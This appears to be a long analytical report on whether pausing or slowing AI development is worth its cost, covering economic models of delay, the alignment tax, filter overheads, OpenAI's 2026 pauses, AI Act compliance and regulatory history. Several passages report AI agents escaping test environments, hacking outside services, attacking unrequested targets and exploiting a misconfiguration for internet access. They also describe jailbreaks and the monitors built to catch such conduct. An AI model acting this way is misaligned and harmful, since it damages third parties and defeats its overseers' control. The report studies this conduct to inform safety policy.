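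Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper and says the paper alone does not support any particular policy. Decision-makers might also leave future generations out, but for less careful reasons. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might then lead such actors to launch AGI sooner, so the techniques would not always lower the risk.

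### Income and longer lives

The benefits of AI include both money and years of life, and the economist Charles Jones shows that the two justify very different risks. In the simplest model in his 2023 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and society should not start using it.

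As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption, so at some point society should stop running the AI. The right time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Under another standard assumption, in which extra consumption loses its value faster, it should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

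Jones also considers a single gamble under the more cautious assumption. Growth of 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. A lower death rate and a higher extinction risk both affect people's chances of survival, so the first can offset the second in a way that extra income can't. This suggests that the best argument against delay is medical rather than economic, at least for people who are already comfortable. Jones notes that poorer people have more to gain from extra income and might reasonably accept more risk for it.

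One of Jones's results seems to contradict the lesson of *Astronomical Waste*, but it too compares using AI now with never using it. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises to about 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer. If society could wait and then use a safer system, later generations would get the longer lives anyway, and caring about them would again favour caution. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety spending and delay, and says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

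### The danger of standing still

A year of waiting carries risks beyond the ordinary deaths counted so far, because a world without more advanced AI still has nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the AI that already exists. As *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out, stopping AI progress today would not stop people from using current systems to spread disinformation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build this into a model and conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner. It also makes society richer, and richer people are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Below the risk-minimising growth rate, faster growth would increase both consumption and safety.

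How far this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous model exists, from step hazard, which comes from each advance to a stronger model. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 roughly halves the total risk, from about 5% to 2.5%. But if the danger comes from switching on a new kind of system, getting there sooner does not reduce it, and getting there with less preparation may increase it.

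The argument is also hard to apply to AI companies, because a race to build AI speeds up one kind of technology, perhaps ahead of the defences against it. The 2024 version of the paper concerned "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up every kind together. According to a forum summary of his paper, Thorstad also objects that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. Getting richer would then give no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a pause needs a better justification than the assumption that standing still is safe, but not that the fastest possible development of AI is safer than a slower one.

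### Learning during the wait

Waiting can also help by revealing how dangerous a technology is, even if nobody makes it safer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually.

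In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. If half the industries using the technology could not stop using it, full adoption should take about 40 years.

A more powerful technology should spread even more slowly, but only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. More capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if its benefits will keep growing for a long time, missing a few early years matters less. This is the opposite of the usual argument that AI's enormous promise is a reason not to delay. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology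 produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Two of the model's assumptions may make waiting look better than it is. The model includes only output and damage, so it leaves out deaths that the new technology could have prevented. It also has society learning about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people can discover a danger only by using a system, they learn little from a general delay, and it would be better to try the system where a failure would do limited harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a similar policy, in which low-risk industries adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait. For example, a company could use AI to plan deliveries while power grid operators waited.

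In Bostrom's model, people learn about the risk by testing a finished system. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 10% of the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence about whether the true risk is 10% or 20%, although repeated failures would expose a very dangerous system. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

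### Whether the time would be well used

All these gains depend on someone using the time to reduce or understand the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this is why a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He therefore proposes slowing the growth of capability without halting it.

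Amodei is right that a month of alignment research can be more useful once there is something realistic to study. When Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic got examples of reckless behaviour that no 2023 model could have produced. But his argument leaves out what governments could have done with a pause in 2023. They could have written laws, trained inspectors and worked out how to verify an international agreement, none of which requires an advanced model. Amodei now lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. His reasoning could also justify putting off a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. To avoid that, it has to specify when the danger of going on outweighs what researchers would learn from a stronger model. Amodei thinks that point has come, mainly because AI is speeding up its own development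 and because a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan shows why this matters by imagining a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months. He takes his inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. With these inputs, safety research would have to cut the danger by a factor of 57 by the end of development to meet the cap. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan's central case assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

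Delay can greatly reduce risk if safety research is productive enough. In one policy, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path later than planned. Its computing power has grown in the meantime, so it can keep using the surplus for safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Cutting the risk by 67 percentage points for at most a year's delay easily passes the break-even test. But the productivity of research is also an assumption, so the result shows only what would have to be true for a pause to work. Gan also describes a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers, which would give safety researchers more time but no computing power.

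Each additional year of pause reduces risk by less, but may still be worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the chance of catastrophe if the leading developer and its rival both pause. In the version where full-speed development would take 18 months, the risk is 6.7% after a two-year pause and 2.3% after a three-year pause. The third year removes 4.4 percentage points, about four times what the break-even rule requires when *H* is 40 and *q* is 0.5. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes it after about 12 months, and the risk is still 29%.

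The best time for a pause is also disputed. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios it is best to speed up first to reach that stage sooner. He also warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. If developers keep improving chips and algorithms during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends.

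A late pause is the better choice only if developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. Gan's model includes the danger from training and running each AI system along the way, and a pause at the end cannot undo harm those systems have already done, such as the Claude break-ins. Until developers can contain their systems more reliably, they have to do some of the waiting before the most dangerous one exists.

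## What safety measures cost AI developers

Models of delay start from an assumed loss of progress. In practice, training a model to behave safely can make it worse at other work, filters use computing power and block some harmless requests, pauses delay research, and laws require staff to write and file documents. Researchers have measured the effects of safety training and filters fairly closely. For pauses and laws, most of the figures come from the companies affected or from groups that support or oppose the law.

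### What safety training does to a model

The idea of an "alignment tax" goes back to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A model trained to be safe may be weaker than the same model without that training, and the difference is the tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it exactly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

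$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

Here *θ*₀ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, *θ* for its parameters afterwards, and *J* for its performance on reasoning problems. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If a model solved 80% of a set of problems before the training and 76% after it, the tax would be four percentage points.

This definition allows a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "inevitably" causes. That rules out a tax of zero by definition, though only experiments can show whether safety training always reduces performance.

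One of the first large experiments was InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI made it by training its earlier model, GPT-3, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using sample answers and rankings from about 40 contractors. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

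People nevertheless liked the new model far better. They preferred even the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. The new model did worse on the standard tests, which measured capability, but better on the contractors' preferences, which came closer to measuring benefit.

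InstructGPT is the best-known case of alignment work improving a product. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, so the result shows only that users gain when a model does what they ask. Teaching a model to refuse a dangerous request is a different task, and the person who made the request doesn't gain from the refusal.

Later work found similar losses. The 2025 survey describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best of the remedies they compared, but a slight loss remained.

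*Safety Tax* (2025) repeated the exercise with reasoning models, in two stages. Training the model to reason made it more capable but less safe. Safety training then restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability. The researchers used two sets of safety examples and found a trade-off, because the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

The baseline matters, though, because the researchers measured the tax from the model's score just after reasoning training, when the model had recently become less safe. A company that would never have released that version loses part of the gain it hoped to keep when it retrains the model, rather than a product it would have sold.

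The loss also depends on how developers carry out safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists several methods that reduce it. One team took its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and filtered them for quality. Another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning so safety training could not change them. A third found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter chains of reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

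A measured tax is therefore the capability lost with one training method at one time, not the loss from safety measures in general. Researchers were still publishing remedies in November 2026, so the problem had not gone away. These experiments all measure capability on tests, and we can't tell from a lower mathematics score how much later a medicine will arrive or whether a programmer would notice the difference.

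### Filters and refused requests

A company can check a model's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of smaller models that screen the user's request and the main model's answer. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing what the classifiers should allow and forbid, generated artificial examples from it, and trained the classifiers on them.

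*Exstill* (2026), which compares how AI companies screen their traffic, reports Anthropic's results from testing its classifiers. On 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic from Claude's users, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly four in every thousand exchanges. Running them added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer users.

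Anthropic estimated that last figure by drawing 1,000 random exchanges from real traffic and calculating how much text each classifier would have to read and write, as *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains. On a fixed set of machines, 23.7% more computation per request would mean answering about a fifth fewer requests.

The computing overhead has since fallen a long way. Anthropic estimated that a later system added an overhead of roughly 1% of computing power on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 0.38, which was a rise in all refusals, but both are small.

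Most of the saving comes from checking only suspicious exchanges closely. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), every exchange is first screened by a probe, a detector that reads the main model's internal activity and uses very little computing power. Only the exchanges it flags go to a separate classifier. In one experiment, this arrangement resisted attacks better than the small separate classifier did alone, and used a hundredth of the computing power. The two detectors make somewhat different mistakes, so each catches some attacks that the other misses.

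An average refusal rate can hide which users are most affected. Suppose a service receives 100 million harmless queries a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If the filter looks for help with biological weapons, many of those 50,000 will probably come from students and scientists who work on dangerous germs for good reasons. The filter could be a daily nuisance in a vaccine laboratory even if the public hardly noticed it, and some of the medical benefits that people expect from AI depend on these students and scientists.

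Making safety checks faster can also make them weaker. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to judge difficult cases, but such a model is slow, so small classifiers select what it reviews. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs it separately from the conversation to avoid keeping users waiting. If the check finishes after the answer has been sent, it can still help OpenAI ban an abusive user, but it can't block the answer.

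These figures measure the computing power that filters use and the access that users lose. The model behind the filter is as capable as before. Filters may also allow an earlier release. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of the stricter protections that its policy requires for more dangerous models. Without an adequate filter, a company with such a policy has to withhold the model from all users, whereas the filter blocks one harmless query in 2,000.

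### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped as a result. OpenAI first shut down its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

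Some work stopped for longer. When OpenAI published its account on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

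OpenAI says that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Experts told Forlini that the company had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power to investigate the hack. Better containment would have avoided that expense, so it was a cost of the accident rather than of safety measures. The same reasoning applies to other consequences of that summer's escapes. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports, and California has sued it over at least 80 incidents. These items don't belong in an estimate of what safety costs a developer, unless they are counted as losses that safety measures could prevent.

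The new monitoring is an ongoing expense. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, much as Anthropic's two-stage filter does. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored.

A burden like that delays a growing company less than one might expect. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every *D* months, and monitoring adds a fraction *k* to the computing power that each job needs. The developer then reaches any given amount of useful work later by

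$$D \log_2(1 + k)$$

If *k* is 0.2 and the doubling time is 12 months (an invented figure), the developer is about three months behind where it would have been, and the gap stays the same for as long as the growth continues. OpenAI's true lag should be shorter, because only part of its work has the full 20% overhead, and that overhead may fall as Anthropic's did.

Safety measures had a modest effect on the release date of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI slowed its work on the model on August 7 and told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 3 it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with other paying customers to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI had announced no earlier date,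 so outsiders can't tell exactly how long the August 7 decision delayed this first release, but it can't have been more than 27 days. OpenAI also kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so most customers got a slightly weaker product.

The next pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, summarizing OpenAI's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Staff also lost internal access to these models until October 1. When training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed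 US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Together, the two-week pause and the September pause lasted about 25 days. METR's latest estimate is that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months. If OpenAI had lost all 25 days of progress, its models' time horizon would be about 15% shorter. The real loss could be smaller, because much research continued during the two-week pause, or larger, because some big runs were delayed for longer. Both pauses were much shorter than the one- to three-year pauses that economists and forecasters have modelled, so they are weak evidence of the effects of a longer one.

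OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in mid-September that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). In November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they were arguing for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They therefore had a reason to stress the cost, though that doesn't make their claim false.

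A competitive cost to OpenAI is not necessarily a loss to anyone else. If a customer buys a rival's model because OpenAI's is late, OpenAI loses a sale, but the customer loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which may be slight. If every developer paused at once, customers would lose more and OpenAI would lose less.

OpenAI also delayed a single model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence, but it might also lead an agent to try to get around an access restriction when it should stop and ask.

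For agents, some safety work also improves the product. Condon describes an incident in which OpenAI agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. A business that gives an agent access to its own files would pay to avoid such behaviour. The delay to version 6.1 kept OpenAI's customers waiting only weeks, because they had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

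Anthropic has since planned a longer delay than either of OpenAI's pauses. It will begin the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had earlier called for a 60-day wait.

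All of this evidence concerns the timing of training and release. It shows that safety measures slow frontier developers, and OpenAI itself says that its stricter demands for evidence slow its releases. It is much less clear whether patients or workers lost anything. Existing products stayed available throughout, and nobody has identified a treatment or discovery that a pause of this length delayed.

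### The cost of complying with AI laws

A law can require a company to prove to outsiders what it does, which costs money even if the company already does everything else the law requires. The European Union's AI Act applies many of its heaviest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses loan applicants. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

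The Center for Data Innovation, which also published Castro's case for safer AI without slower progress, gave a far more alarming estimate the same year. It put the cost at €31 billion over five years for Europe's economy and up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the cost study behind these estimates, objected to how the Center used their numbers. Nearly all of the €400,000 is the cost of building and running a quality-management system, and the highest figures assume a company has none of the required procedures in place. Many companies already have them, especially those that make medical devices or other regulated products.

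Both estimates were forecasts, and nobody can yet check them against actual compliance costs because most of the high-risk duties have not taken effect. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment, which came into force six days before that date, delayed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

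The postponement shows that some of the burden came from late technical standards. These would tell companies how to comply, and a company can't budget for a requirement when it doesn't know what will satisfy it. Some would have spent too much to be sure of complying, while others might have kept a product out of Europe. Clear standards would reduce that expense without weakening the law, so the delay is poor evidence that the duties themselves are too costly. The delay also harms the public, since job applicants rejected by a biased system will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

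California's transparency law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less and applies to far fewer companies. Developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so it has no direct effect on release dates. By contrast, the US government's intervention in June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use.

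Complying with a second law may also cost less than complying with the first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its definition of "systemic" risk includes the catastrophic risks named in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. OpenAI already does much of the underlying work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, under its own safety rules. The cost of a law is only the cost of the work it adds, so a company's total spending on safety would greatly overstate it.

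For a frontier developer, the added cost is probably small. Even the maximum fine under SB 53 is less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate one hack. The EU's high-risk duties are more likely to hurt a ten-person company that sells hiring software, because writing procedures and keeping records costs much the same whether a firm has a hundred customers or a million. If such a company gives up, its customers lose a useful product, but frontier models remain just as capable. Some AI products have reached Europeans late, although privacy and competition law explain the best-known cases better than the AI Act does.

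## How safety rules and accidents affected other technologies

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation. Older technologies have a longer record, which economists have used to compare companies, products and countries that faced a rule with others that did not. The record also includes several serious accidents, which are relevant because supporters of caution often argue that one disaster would delay AI longer than any precaution would.

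### Rules that reduced innovation

When a French company reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on several other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to measure how regulation affects invention. Its data covered 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007, all of which started with 10 to 100 employees.

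Larger companies are generally more likely to file patents, but the share that files them dips among companies with just under 50 employees. These companies seem reluctant to grow, so they have less reason to invent something that would expand their business. Because companies of different sizes also differ in other ways, Aghion and colleagues ran a stricter test of how 20,640 exporting manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

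Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, leaving the economy about 3% smaller after 30 years than it would otherwise be. The loss is in incremental patents, with no fall in radical ones. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for an invention big enough to justify coming under the rules. The model treats the rules purely as a tax, so it leaves out any benefits to workers, such as fewer injuries.

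These figures help test bolder claims. CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, says that France and Germany grew at a quarter of the American and Chinese rate because EU regulation slowed their use of digital technology. It offers no data to separate regulation from other causes. A tenth of a percentage point a year is a serious loss, but far too small to explain that gap.

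Privacy law has had a different effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

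The apps that left had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. The new apps that were never launched could matter more. Developers launch an app if they expect it to earn more than it costs to make, and GDPR raised costs and lowered revenue. If developers could predict success, the law would have deterred only apps that few people would have used. But the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as sharply as the total, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

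This study had no good comparison group, because GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, cite serious doubts that the law caused the exits. Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, Apple's store had no similar wave of exits, and Europe supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue. The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss, because new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too, but a worldwide slowdown in a crowded market would have produced much the same pattern. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers suggest that the law had a real effect but probably reduced new apps by less than half, even allowing for the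 developers the survey missed because they had gone out of business.

Investors also became more cautious. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes an analysis of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019, which found that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after GDPR, and by about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and that investors shifted towards companies closer to home.

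But these figures are relative, so part of the gap may come from an American boom. Martin and von Grafenstein note that total venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, while American investment in AI took off in 2018, the year GDPR took effect.

Martin and von Grafenstein still conclude that GDPR has significantly harmed European innovation on balance. The evidence includes a Scandinavian medical research project whose members said they had spent more time complying with GDPR than doing research. German survey data up to 2020 show no fall in total innovation but a small shift from products new to the market to products new only to the company selling them. This is the reverse of the French result, where radical inventions survived and incremental ones suffered. The kind of innovation a rule discourages seems to depend on which activities it makes more expensive.

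Counts of apps or deals don't measure privacy, so they don't settle whether GDPR was worth having. *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review, also finds mostly harm to companies, but it reports some objective improvements in privacy.

### Rules that prompt companies to invent

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can benefit the companies they regulate. A company may overlook wasteful processes until a rule forces it to examine them, and the improvements it makes may save more money than the rule costs. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and test it in several versions. In the weak version, regulation prompts innovation. In the strong version, the innovation is worth more than the rule costs, so the company or country becomes more competitive. In the narrow version, rules that set a goal but leave the method open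 prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe the method.

The weak version has good support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* combines 58 papers and finds that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation, and that flexible rules can foster it. But this is a modest claim, because a limit on pollution creates demand for better filters, and the engineers who invent them have less time to invent other things. Martin and von Grafenstein cite research finding a similar pattern after GDPR, when companies patented more privacy technology while the total number of patents stayed the same.

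The strong version is much more doubtful. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely, but the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for individual companies. One possible reason is that a rule drives out weak companies and shifts production to stronger ones, which helps the country but not the companies that close.

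Cohen and Tubb consider their results consistent with the strong version. That seems generous, because most of the estimates can't be distinguished from zero and the OECD calls the evidence inconclusive. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) describes a study in which Lanoie and colleagues tested both versions together and found that regulation increased spending on research but still left businesses worse off.

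This evidence counts against the idea that safety rules usually ruin an industry, because such large losses would be hard to miss in 2,000 estimates, but it doesn't justify telling a company that safety will pay for itself. An AI law that required reliable containment would probably improve it, whether or not the law raised any developer's profits.

### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that flourished under strict safety rules. Airlines carried roughly 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than four billion in 2019, so the rules didn't stop the industry from growing, though it is unclear how much they improved safety.

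Aviation could hardly have grown so much without becoming safer. Airlines operated nearly 40 million flights in 2019. At the 1959 rate that Eguiluz and colleagues cite, one fatal crash for every 25,000 departures, about four flights a day would have ended in a fatal crash, and few people would have been willing to fly. This doesn't show whether each particular safety rule was worth having.

Medical devices allow a more precise test because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes relaxes its rules for one type of device but not others. The FDA sorts devices by risk. Makers of Class I devices, the least risky, generally only have to register their facilities. For Class II, a company usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs $24 million and takes ten months on average. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and formal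 approval, which cost $75 million on average. These averages come from a survey of mostly young companies.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a lower regulatory class. Manufacturers find these moves hard to predict, so Rogers could compare the devices that moved with similar ones that did not.

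| Move | Innovation | New companies entering | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Patents and FDA submissions up 140–315% | Up 600% | No significant rise |
| Class II to Class I | Modest rise in patents | Up 72% | Significant fall |

Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices also fell by 32% after moves to Class I.

The increases after moves from Class III are large partly because they start from low numbers. Fiedler, commenting on an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, put the rise at 15 patents a year from a base of eight. He described the evidence on adverse events after these moves as mixed and somewhat noisy. Some increase in injuries could therefore have gone undetected.

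The fall in injuries after devices moved to Class I is surprising, because the move removed safety rules. Rogers attributes it to manufacturers' greater legal liability. When a patient sued over a Class II device, the manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that it had complied with the FDA's requirements. Without those requirements it lost this defence, so an unsafe product could cost it more. The improvement came mainly from larger companies, which fits this explanation, because a small company can escape a large damages award by going bankrupt. The FDA also deregulated some devices whose manufacturers had already lost the defence, and the safety of those devices did not detectably change.

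Rogers found that the rules had held back a great deal of invention and that relaxing them did no clear harm. These results count against the view that safety rules never slow innovation, but they are not a good argument for abolishing the rules. The devices had been in use for years, so engineers knew how they failed, and the threat of lawsuits remained. Rogers warns that relaxing rules too early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the danger. He calls review before sale "a compelling approach for high-risk, groundbreaking innovations".

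### When accidents hold a technology back

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a fairly clear case of an accident causing more delay than a precaution would have. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor triggered software that pushed the nose down. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Before lifting the ban, they required Boeing to make the software compare two sensors and pilots to train for the fault in a simulator. Taking these steps at the start would probably have delayed the aircraft by much less. Aviation as a whole continued during the grounding, though, and passengers could use other aircraft.

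Nuclear power suffered a much wider setback after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that the number of plants worldwide immediately began to grow more slowly and never regained its earlier pace. The slowdown was concentrated in democracies, which had most of the plants. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays.

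With fewer new reactors, countries burned more fossil fuel. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect air pollution, then converted the extra pollution into years of life lost. They calculate that people worldwide lost about 318 million years of life because of the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl, including 141 million in the United States. The paper is preliminary, and they warn against taking the figure literally.

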